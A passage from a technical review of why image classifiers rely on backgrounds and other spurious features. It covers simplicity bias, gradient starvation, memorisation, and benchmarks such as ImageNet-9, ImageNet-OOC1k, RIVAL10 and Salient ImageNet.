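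Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found an even stronger effect. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. In a "linear" feature, one class has low values and the other has high values, so one cut separates them. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate along the scale, so separating them takes more cuts. Each example had one linear feature and many slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, they shuffled the values of some features among the test examples to see which ones the network used. Shuffling all the slab features made no difference, even when there were 249 of them, while shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance. Networks trained without the linear feature learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

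In the image version, each picture had a handwritten digit in one half and a small photograph in the other. Zeros were always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues trained networks on a dataset in which the linear feature could support only 95% accuracy, while every slab feature could support 100%. The networks still relied only on the linear feature, and their test accuracy was about 95%. Trying many combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings did not improve it. The networks' accuracy on the training data was 98% to almost 100%, more than the linear feature could provide, so they must have memorised many of the examples that the linear feature misclassified.

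It is less clear how much this applies to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier experiments used semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supplied a definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than modern image classifiers. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in images where texture determines the class. The networks learned from a few low-frequency components (broad, smooth variations across the image), even though the many high-frequency components, which carry fine detail, predicted the class better.

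However, "simple" does not always mean smooth. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that training picks up the traces of cameras and compression because these are simpler than high-level concepts, yet the traces consist largely of fine detail. This explanation risks being circular without a measure of simplicity that is independent of what networks learn. Hermann and Lampinen's measurements avoid this problem because they were made on untrained networks and still predicted the outcome of training.

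Shah and colleagues removed the easy feature and showed that the networks in these experiments could learn the harder ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same outcome from a different intervention. The researchers trained a network, identified the main directions in its weights, and trained again while preventing any change along those directions. After repeated rounds, the networks had learned more varied features, even in a case of extreme simplicity bias.

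### Fading gradients and memorised exceptions

One reason networks may not go on to learn the harder features is that the training signal fades. In the logistic update, each image's weight is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(y·s)). This factor falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.02 once the image's score reaches 4 in the correct direction.

Suppose the background matches the class in 900 of 1,000 images, and the classifier has so far used only the background. The background's weight stops growing when its contribution to the score reaches about 2.2. Each of the 900 matching images then has a factor of 0.1 and each of the 100 exceptions has a factor of 0.9, so the two groups pull equally hard on this weight in opposite directions. Both groups still pull the classifier towards learning the shape, but their combined pull has dropped from 500 to 180, and half of it comes from the exceptions. If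 the network memorises the exceptions, most of the remaining pull towards the shape disappears as well. If the background matched the class in every image, this pull would fade towards zero without any memorisation.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which frequent features reduce the gradient available for learning rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with points on a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. In one arrangement, no straight line separated the two classes, and the network used both coordinates. A slight shift of the points made a straight line sufficient, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods of regularisation did not change this. Li, Kumar and Pathak later measured the gradients of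 a text classifier during training. The gradient from examples that fitted the spurious correlation quickly vanished, while the gradient from the exceptions started high and then decayed. (The gradients of generative classifiers, which learn to model the whole input, did not fade in this way.)

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, examined how networks fit the exceptions to a correlation. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where few of the blond people were men. They gave each group, defined by hair colour and gender, equal total weight in the loss, so a network could not lower the loss much by ignoring blond men. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst group. The largest networks classified every training image correctly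 but misclassified more than 60% of test images in their worst group. They had fitted the blond men in the training set without learning to recognise blond men in general. On the Waterbirds benchmark, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training images had errors of at least 42.4%.

Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours whichever solution requires the least memorisation. This can favour spurious features, as it did in their artificial dataset of 3,000 examples. The spurious features matched the class in 90% of the examples, so a model that used them would need to memorise the 300 exceptions. The core features were noisy, and the best rule based on them alone would get about 16% of the examples wrong, leaving roughly 480 to memorise. Models large enough to memorise got about 55% of the worst group wrong, compared with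 28.5% for the best small model. When the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise, larger models no longer did worse.

In a linear version of the problem, they proved that this preference can raise the error in the worst group to at least two-thirds. The model memorises with random features like those in the chance example, combining their weights to change the score of one training image while barely affecting any other. The proof applies only when the spurious feature matches the class in at least 99.95% of the examples, so the evidence for weaker correlations is experimental.

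### Reliance without a difference in simplicity

The core features were noisy in Sagawa and colleagues' artificial data and hard to learn in the experiments on simplicity. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two reasons why models would use the background even if the core feature were both easy to learn and perfectly reliable.

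The first reason is the size of the weights. Some training methods tend towards the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more images takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger collection contains more unusual ones. A model can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the background for images where it matches the class and the core features mainly for the exceptions. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions, divided by the size needed to fit all the images, in both cases without the background. For a background feature of +1 or −1, they proved that its weight is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Switching a matching background then lowers the score by at least 1.2, so an image with a score of 1 is misclassified.

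The second reason is that training stops before it has undone its early steps. Suppose the shape and background each have a value of +1 or −1, and the shape always matches the class while the background matches it with probability p. In the smallest adequate set of weights, the background's weight is zero. But the first update gives the background a weight proportional to 2p − 1, and later updates shrink as the loss falls. Under a loss similar to the logistic one, the background's weight levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.1 for p = 0.9, while the shape's weight grows with the logarithm of training time. After 1,000 units of time the background has about 17% as much weight as the shape, and after a million it still has about 8%. This classifier gets all its training images right, but it can make mistakes if the background becomes more prominent or the shape weaker.

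To isolate the second effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the class and one with a feature that didn't. They then repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an image doesn't change the weights needed to fit it, so the first effect could not explain any difference. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more sensitive to changes in the spurious feature, for both handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

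The same study shows that a feature can affect the result without correlating with the label. In one experiment, most pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, regardless of the animal. When all the test pictures were greenish, accuracy fell by about 20% or more. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to a less obvious correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. In another experiment, they added a line to one colour channel of every image. When they made the line brighter at test time, accuracy fell by about 27% or more.

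### Training as a game

In 2026, Li and colleagues used evolutionary game theory to describe how the balance between core and shortcut features changes during training. Their definition of a shortcut depends on how a particular model behaves when two features conflict. To compare the ground with the animal, take pairs of images that show the same animal on different ground. For each pair, score 1 if the model gives both images the same label and 0 if not, then subtract 1 if their true labels are the same. Call the average Sground. Then do the same for pairs that show different animals on the same ground, and call that average Sanimal. The ground is a shortcut relative to the animal if Sground is less than Sanimal, and the shortcut bias is

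(Sanimal − Sground) / 2.

A model that classifies only by the ground gives different labels to two cows on different ground, so Sground is −1. It gives the same label to a cow and a camel that both stand on grass, so Sanimal is +1, and the shortcut bias is 1. For a model that classifies only by the animal, both averages and the bias are zero.

Li and colleagues prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut under this definition, and that every imperfect model has at least one shortcut relative to the core feature. They prove the second result by treating the model's own predictions as a feature, so it shows only that the model makes mistakes, without identifying anything in the image that causes them.

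In the game, each training image is a player with two strategies: it can pull the network's weights towards the core feature or towards the shortcut. Its payoff is the drop in its own loss after an update, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads. In one example, using values chosen for Li and colleagues' formulas, the network has already partly learned the shortcut. An image that pulls towards the core feature gets a payoff of 1.2 if the update goes towards the core feature and -0.6 if it goes towards the shortcut. An image that pulls towards the shortcut gets 0.3 if the update goes towards the core feature and 0.6 if it goes towards the shortcut. Every image would get its highest payoff if they all pulled towards the core feature. But if the update is an even mixture, pulling towards the core feature yields 0.3 and pulling towards the shortcut yields 0.45, so the shortcut strategy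 spreads. With these values, the core strategy spreads only if at least 57% of the images already follow it.

This applies to full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set. In mini-batch training, each update uses a small random group of images. A few images that follow the core strategy may land in the same group and gain the full 1.2, so their strategy can spread from a small minority. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, full-batch training settles on the shortcut and mini-batch training on the core feature.

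In one experiment, a network learned to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in coloured images, where colour matched the class 90% of the time. The network learned to use colour quickly and later relied mainly on the digits. Smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it. Full-batch and mini-batch training both fitted all the training images, but test accuracy was 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with batches of 128.

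The accuracy figures only weakly support the theory, because the colours in the test set matched the classes as often as in training. Both networks scored well above the 90% possible from colour alone, so even the network trained with full batches used more than colour. The measurements of shortcut bias are more relevant. The theory also assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features. When Li and colleagues looked for such parts in the last hidden layer of a trained network, they found three neurons for the digits and one for colour, but the network was small and the task simple.

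### Where the explanations disagree

Simplicity bias and the mechanisms that Nagarajan and colleagues describe account for different observations. In Shah and colleagues' study, both halves of the picture always matched the class, so there were no exceptions to memorise. The network ignored the photograph of a car or truck, which a difference in ease of learning explains well. When Nagarajan and colleagues repeated the matching images ten to one, the features stayed the same and only their frequencies changed, so simplicity can't explain the increased reliance. Together, the two experiments support Nagarajan and colleagues' conclusion that no single mechanism is responsible.

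Researchers disagree more about the effect of mini-batches. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies mini-batch training on a task whose core feature requires a non-linear combination of inputs, as Hermann and Lampinen's hard feature does. It proves that the network learns a linear shortcut first, and that an amount of data large enough to learn the core feature without the shortcut is not enough when the shortcut is present. Shah and colleagues also proved that mini-batch training can lead a network to rely almost entirely on the simple feature.

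Part of this conflict is only apparent. Li and colleagues agree that the network learns the shortcut first. The batches in Shah and colleagues' proof are a fixed fraction of the training set, so they are not small in the sense that matters for the game-theoretic result. Hermann and Lampinen's test with binary digits used full batches, which also fits that result. But Shah and colleagues' experiments varied the batch size and still found networks that used only the simple feature. Small batches may therefore reduce reliance on a shortcut in some tasks, but the evidence is against a general rule that they lead networks to use the core feature.

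The explanations also differ on what more data would do. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, made up of a rule and the information needed to correct its errors. If a background rule is right 90% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per image. A perfect shape rule that takes 10,000 more bits to describe therefore gives a shorter total only with more than about 21,000 images. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark switched from simple to complex features in the order the theory predicts. The theory also implies that more data will not remove the background's influence if the background still helps with blurred or hidden objects. This may be why CLIP and OpenCLIP had similar gaps between usual and unusual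 neighbours despite their different training data.

Findings on model size also conflict. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse on the exceptions, while Gairola and colleagues found that larger networks were somewhat better at recognising objects beside unusual neighbours. The models that did worse in the first study had memorised all their training images. A network trained on hundreds of millions of web images may be unable to memorise them all, so extra capacity could go into learning the objects. Neither study tested this explanation.

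## How much accuracy each kind of feature supplies

To measure how much an ordinary classifier depends on the background, researchers separate objects from their backgrounds, recombine them and compare accuracy. For example, they might test the classifier on the same elephant against its original savannah, a city street and plain black, and then on the savannah without the elephant. Because the cut follows the object's outline, it only approximately separates class-related features from class-irrelevant ones.

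### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark that many later studies cite. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images, and made seven altered versions of the dataset. The last column below gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. Random guessing would give 11%.

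| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 86.0% |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | 32.9% |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with copies of a strip of background | Unchanged | 40.5% |
| No-FG | Black shape with the object's outline | Unchanged | 42.2% |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 63.2% |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class | 73.8% |
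| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class | 53.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in the list | 48.8% |

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on the three versions that lack the object, and these networks classified about 40 to 50% of the original photographs correctly. Backgrounds can therefore provide a good deal of accuracy when there are only nine broad classes. A network trained on images that include objects may use the backgrounds less. On tiled backgrounds (Only-BG-T), a ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of photographs from the same nine classes scored 43.6%, but one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes scored 17.8%.

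Xiao and colleagues subtracted accuracy on Mixed-Rand from accuracy on Mixed-Same to measure how much a mismatched background lowers accuracy. Both versions contain pasted objects, so damage from the pasting should largely cancel out. The gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why the gap was smaller with ImageNet training. Splitting the nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding training images hardly changed it.

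The network in the table classified about 35% of the test images correctly in the original version but incorrectly on a random background. This figure probably overstates how many images it could classify only with the background's help, because pasting also lowers accuracy. The network lost 12 points between the originals and Mixed-Same, where the background still fitted the class, and another 20 between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

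Backgrounds chosen to mislead the network had a much larger effect. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. The most misleading insect background made it label 52% of the objects from other classes as insects. The 87.5% figure is a worst case, because an object counts even if only one of the many backgrounds causes the error. On random backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained on the larger set still got 75.6% right.

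Training on images with random backgrounds made networks depend much less on backgrounds. A network trained on Mixed-Rand scored 71.5% on Mixed-Rand and 71.1% on Mixed-Next, far above the scores in the table, and only about 15% on backgrounds alone. But on the original photographs it scored 73.2% instead of 86.0%.

Most of this 13-point loss seems to come from training on pasted images, and less than two points from making the backgrounds random. In Xiao and colleagues' full results, a network trained on Mixed-Same scored only 75.0% on the original photographs, even though that dataset's backgrounds still predicted the class.

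### From match and mismatch to distance

ImageNet-9 treats every background as either matching or not, so a fish on a lizard's rock and a fish in a concert hall are equally mismatched. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) graded the mismatch on a scale instead in *How Far Is Too Far?*. Their benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, has 1,137 backgrounds and 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes, all taken from ImageNet's validation images. They tested 35 models, including convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, vision transformers (networks that divide an image into patches and combine information across them) and CLIP.

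The scale comes from the last layer of trained classifiers. This layer holds one list of weights for each class, and classes that a network recognises by similar features tend to have similar lists. For two lists u and v, the distance is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) are 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 apart, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are 1 apart. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of entries.

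Bersch and colleagues calculated these distances for every pair of ImageNet classes in ten classifiers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. Each background keeps the class of its source photograph, and all object classes are ranked from nearest to farthest from that class. For a background from a photograph of a hen, other birds have low ranks.

The researchers first tested objects and backgrounds separately. When they put objects on black, white or random noise, accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. Six representative models averaged 13.3% accuracy on backgrounds alone, while guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one, compared with 2.9% expected by chance.

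The loss of 12 to 16 points and the accuracy of 13.3% are similar only by coincidence. The loss measures how much the background adds when the object is visible, while the accuracy measures how well the model does with the background alone. If backgrounds identified the class only in pictures whose objects the model would recognise anyway, removing them would not lower accuracy, yet the model would still score 13.3% on backgrounds alone. A model's accuracy therefore can't be divided into an object share and a background share that add up to the total.

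Bersch and colleagues then made 953,862 composite images from 260 of the backgrounds. Accuracy fell from the 25 nearest ranks to the 25 furthest for all 35 models, including CLIP. The drop ranged from 9 to 19 points and averaged 14.5. These figures exclude the loss between the original photographs and the first composites, which may come partly from the pasting.

The result could be circular, because the scale came from ten classifiers, eight of which were also among the models tested. But accuracy also fell by 13.3 points for models from families that had not contributed to the scale. Bersch and colleagues then built a new scale from three networks that had learned their features without labels, training only a final layer for each on ImageNet labels. With this scale, accuracy fell by 12.0 points.

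When the researchers instead ranked classes by distance using how similar their photographs looked, CLIP's encoding of their names, or their positions in WordNet (a dictionary that arranges words by meaning), accuracy generally fell at first and then rose again. The steady decline therefore depends on using classifiers to measure distance. Nobody has tested whether this scale matches people's judgments of which objects and scenes belong together.

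### Backgrounds that reverse the trend

Accuracy declines with distance on average, but not for every background. For each of the 260 backgrounds, Bersch and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between distance and accuracy, which is −1 if accuracy falls at every step and +1 if it rises at every step. The correlation was negative or zero for 184 backgrounds and positive for the other 76. For 25 of those 76, it was above 0.5, so objects far from the background's class were clearly easier to recognise than objects close to it.

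The strongest declines came mostly from natural scenes such as fields and seas, while reversals were more common among human-related scenes such as roads and rooms. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that natural scenes may create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, since a table or a yard can plausibly hold almost anything.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, also found that the effect varies greatly with the combination of object and background. Li pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared accuracy with that for the same objects on plain grey. A group of 20 ImageNet classifiers was less accurate on 58 of the 64 combinations than on grey, so an unfamiliar background is usually worse than none. But the background changed accuracy for dogs by at most about 2 points, while putting aeroplanes in front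 of buildings lowered it by 51.

Rarity alone doesn't explain the worst cases. Aeroplanes with buildings were a difficult combination, yet 37% of the aeroplane pictures in COCO, the source of Li's photographs, also show a building. Trucks at sea were also difficult, and that combination is rare, with only 2% of COCO's truck pictures showing the sea.

### Cropping to the object

Pasting an object on black or grey removes its context but makes the image unlike an ordinary photograph. Cropping the photograph to a box around the object alters the image less. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) used a detection program to find the box and tested two models on the crops without retraining them. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP2 is a model trained on images with captions. They also tested ConvNeXt on crops of the centre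 of the picture. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the whole image, in percentage points.

| Test images | ConvNeXt, object crop | ConvNeXt, centre crop | SigLIP2, object crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.1 | +0.5 | −5.0 |
| Hard ImageNet (backgrounds closely tied to the class) | −4.9 | 0.0 | −17.1 |
| CounterAnimal (animals on rare backgrounds) | +6.0 | +5.1 | +0.6 |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and viewpoints) | +13.6 | +11.8 | −1.2 |
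| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them) | +19.6 | +3.4 | +3.7 |

On cropped versions of ordinary ImageNet images, ConvNeXt lost almost no accuracy, far less than the 12 to 16 points lost in Bersch and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible because a crop keeps some background in the corners of the box, enlarges the object and leaves no cut edge around it. Estimates of how much context contributes therefore depend heavily on how researchers remove it. Errors in finding the object also affect the results, and Janouskova and colleagues attribute the losses on Hard ImageNet to these errors.

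The gains on unusual backgrounds need the same caution. On CounterAnimal and ObjectNet, a centre crop achieved most of the improvement. It removes some background but also makes the object larger, so size may account for part of the gain. On ImageNet-A, the object crop helped ConvNeXt much more than the centre crop did, so removing the background or finding an off-centre object probably mattered more there.

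How much accuracy depends on the background also varies with the type of classifier. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tests a classifier built from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The classifier adds noise to a picture and chooses the label that best helps the generator remove it. Changing the background lowered this classifier's accuracy by 15 to 19 points, compared with about 2 for OpenCLIP. With the background removed, the diffusion classifier scored 81.3% and OpenCLIP 97.1%. This is probably because the generator has to reconstruct the whole picture, and in these tests most of the error fell on the background. Li, Kumar and Pathak found that the training signal in generative classifiers did not fade as it did in ordinary ones, but generative classifiers can evidently still depend on the background.

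### Cut edges, size and outlines

When an object is cut out and pasted onto a new background, a change in accuracy may come from the background or from the editing. Visible edges, changes in the object's size, and outlines that remain after the object is removed all have effects that are particularly hard to separate from the effect of the background.

Xiao and colleagues controlled for edges by comparing one pasted version with another. Bersch and colleagues measured the jumps in brightness and colour along the edges of objects in 30,000 composites. Accounting for these jumps barely changed the relation between distance and accuracy, from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks.

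Li pasted each object back onto its own photograph and counted each classifier's correct answers before and after. Li excluded any classifier whose count changed by more than 8 on a set of 800 images. In the main experiment, Li used 20 classifiers to find the hardest assignment of the eight backgrounds to the eight objects, and another 20 to test that assignment on new photographs. Of the second 20, 14 passed the paste-back check. Their accuracy averaged 50.3% on random assignments and 43.7% on the hardest one, a drop of 6.6 points.

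An object pasted onto its own surroundings has a less visible edge than one pasted onto a foreign scene, so this check may miss some of the damage. But Li also blurred the edges in one test and trimmed a pixel from them in another, and the drop in accuracy stayed between 6 and 7 points. Most of that drop came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those two combinations, the hardest remaining assignment lowered accuracy by only about 3 points.

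Object size can mislead because smaller objects are harder to recognise and size is itself a clue to the class. Li dealt with both problems by resizing every object so that its longer side was 134 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Bersch and colleagues varied size and position at random, without regard to distance, and checked that neither changed much along the scale. They then adjusted statistically for size, position, and the difficulty of each background and cut-out object. This reduced the average decline from 14.5 to 9.9 points, but all 35 models still showed a decline.

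In ImageNet-9, the size of the removed box provides some information about the class. Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects against black, so it could not have learned anything from natural backgrounds. It still scored about 23% on images from which they had removed the object, twice the rate expected from guessing. A network trained on Mixed-Rand scored about 15% on such images, so box size raises accuracy less for some networks than for others.

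A network can use an object's outline even when the object itself has been removed. The network trained on Mixed-Rand scored 15.3% when the removed area was a rectangle, but 26.7% on No-FG images, where the removed area has the object's shape. No-FG images therefore still contain class-related information, since a black silhouette of a bird is recognisable as a bird. This probably explains why a network trained on No-FG scored 70.9% on other No-FG images but only 48.9% on ordinary photographs.

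*Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) examines programs that identify individual jaguars by their coats. A blacked-out jaguar still reveals the animal's pose and the camera's framing, so the paper uses an image generator to fill the gap with plausible scenery. It measures reliance on the background by dividing the program's score on these filled backgrounds by its score on the animals alone.

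A program that fills the gap left by a removed object might put the object back, because it learns what usually appears in a scene. For example, it might fill a gap on a flower with an insect. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the tiled strips, which look unnatural but don't add new objects. Bersch and colleagues used a filling program, but a person supervised it, reran it when necessary and rejected backgrounds that still looked wrong.

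None of these controls covers everything that makes an object fit a scene. A truck pasted onto the sea may have the wrong perspective, lighting and shadow as well as an unlikely location. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate such visual mismatches from the mismatch between classes.

### Adding noise instead of cutting

Another way to avoid cut edges is to keep both the object and the background in the photograph and damage only one of them. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) did this with RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. People had outlined the object in each photograph. The researchers added random noise to either the object or the background, at seven strengths, and repeated each test ten times. If a model relies mainly on the object, noise there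 should lower its accuracy more than noise on the background.

Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā their average. Moayeri and colleagues define relative foreground sensitivity as

(a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The sensitivity lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest gap possible between the two accuracies, given their average. Suppose a model scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object. The average is 80%, so the gap could be at most 40 points, and the sensitivity is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A model that scores 60% and 40% has the same 20-point gap, but its average is 50%, so the gap could have been 100 points and the sensitivity is 0.2.

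On average, models were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background. But in many models, background noise often did more harm for ships and birds. This suggests that the models relied heavily on water to recognise ships and on branches to recognise birds.

Adversarially trained ResNets, which are trained on images with small changes computed to mislead them, had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of all the groups tested, much lower than ordinary ResNets. This was the most surprising result because researchers had linked vulnerability to such changes with dependence on backgrounds, which adversarial training might therefore be expected to reduce. The strength of the changes used in training made little difference.

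Two other observations support this finding. When Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey, adversarially trained ResNets were among the models that lost the most accuracy. Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training did not reduce the accuracy gap between images with matched and random backgrounds. This may be because adversarial training discourages models from using fine patterns, including those on the object, while broad background features such as blue water survive small changes. Neither study tested this explanation.

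In the noise test, the researchers controlled for model accuracy and region size. After they trained a new final layer for each model, all the models scored at least 90% on the undamaged test images. Equal noise on every pixel puts more total noise into the larger region, so they repeated the test with equal total noise in each region and got similar results.

The test still can't fully distinguish between a model that uses the background and one that is disturbed by noise in it. The noise could interfere with how a network processes the object, even if the network got no information about the class from the background. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that this interference affects transformers less than ResNets, which would complicate comparisons between the two.

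### A few pixels are enough

All these tests treat the object and the background as whole regions. Carter, Jain and colleagues instead looked for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a network confident in its answer, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021). Their program repeatedly blanks out the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least. The remaining pixels are those that best support the prediction, whether they lie in the object or the background.

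They applied this to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Keeping 5% of the pixels leaves about 51 scattered dots. The accuracy of one of their networks, a small ResNet, was as follows:

| Pixels kept | Network trained on whole images | New network trained on images with the same share of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | – |
| 5%, chosen by the program | 92.5% | 92.5% |
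| 5%, chosen at random | 10.0% | 50.3% |

Four people tried to classify 100 images that the program had reduced to 5% of their pixels. They were right 19.2% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown whole images. A network trained to resist adversarial changes was also confident about sets of pixels that looked meaningless to people. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing that belongs to it.

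Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the reduced images to check that the dots were more than a quirk of one network. The new networks did as well as the old one, and the test also worked when the program had chosen the pixels using a different type of network. The researchers conclude that the dots are real statistical patterns in the dataset.

However, the choice of pixels can reveal the class. The program starts from the network's prediction and keeps the pixels that favour it, so the positions of the dots depend on that prediction. A new network could learn to recognise the arrangement as well as the colours. Random dots don't have this problem, and they gave an accuracy of 50%, which is five times the rate expected from guessing but far below 92.5%.

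The sets of pixels also differ between networks. One network classified 94.8% of its own reduced images correctly, but a second network of the same type, trained separately on whole images, got only 25.8% of them right. Evidently, many different sets of pixels can support the same answer, and each network responds to only some of them.

For ImageNet photographs, Carter and colleagues used a faster version of the program, which blanks out many pixels at a time. On average, 9.1% of the pixels were enough to keep the Inception v3 network's confidence at 90% or higher. A new copy of the network, trained and tested on images reduced to 10% of their pixels, was 71.4% accurate, compared with about 77% for the original on whole photographs.

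Many of the remaining pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza they were on the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 photographs, they clustered near the borders. But the faster program also tended to select border pixels on CIFAR-10, where the slower one found different sets of pixels that worked equally well. The clustering shows that border pixels can support a confident prediction, but it is weaker evidence that the network depends on them when given the whole photograph.

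## Finding each kind of feature inside a trained network

A drop in accuracy on altered images shows that a network depends on something outside the object, but not whether that something is grass, water or a bird feeder. To find out, researchers examine the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. They work out what image content makes each number large, then ask people whether that content belongs to the object.

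### From single units to labelled regions

The last layer before the scores in a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, each of which outputs one number, its activation. A class's score is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant, so a unit with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the score. Singla and Feizi averaged each unit's contribution over the training images that the network assigned to a class. The five patterns they showed workers for each class came from the five units with the highest averages. They used an adversarially trained network because its units tend to respond to things people can recognise.

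For each unit, the workers saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the images that a program had altered to raise the activation further. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers two things. In one case, the heatmap covered a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires.

Singla and Feizi then extended each judgment from five images to 65, the 5% of the class's training images with the highest activation. They used the heatmaps as masks marking where the feature was, which gave a dataset of 52,521 images. To check the extension, workers compared the five images with the highest activations among the 65 to the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious units (95%), most workers agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing in both groups. The check did not cover the 1,000 core units.

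Singla and Feizi used the masks to damage one feature without changing the rest of the image. They added random noise to the masked region, weak enough that the content stayed recognisable, and measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. They chose noise over blacking out the region because the training images had no black patches, and that unfamiliarity alone might have lowered the network's accuracy.

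| Class | Feature that received noise | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Space bar | Other keys | 46.2 |
| Band aid | Fingers | 41.5 |
| Plate | Food | 32.3 |
| Butterfly | Flowers | 21.5 |
| Potter's wheel | Vase | 21.5 |

Each figure comes from 65 images, so the drop for "space bar" amounts to 30 images. The pattern was even clearer for the class "drake", where the network classified 95.4% of the unaltered images correctly. Noise on a spurious feature such as the water lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core feature such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature did.

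Across all the classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions, but Moayeri and colleagues found that models were on average more sensitive to noise on the object. This may be because Moayeri and colleagues used the entire background, whereas a spurious region in Salient ImageNet is one that already matters to an important unit.

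Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the masks to all 1,000 classes and more than a million images. In tests of 42 models, transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks were.

### Combinations of units

With 2,048 units for 1,000 classes, one unit must often contribute to several classes. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, point out that the same unit can count as core for one class and spurious for another, even when the images look quite different. The top five units for a class may also respond to nearly the same images. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for combinations of units.

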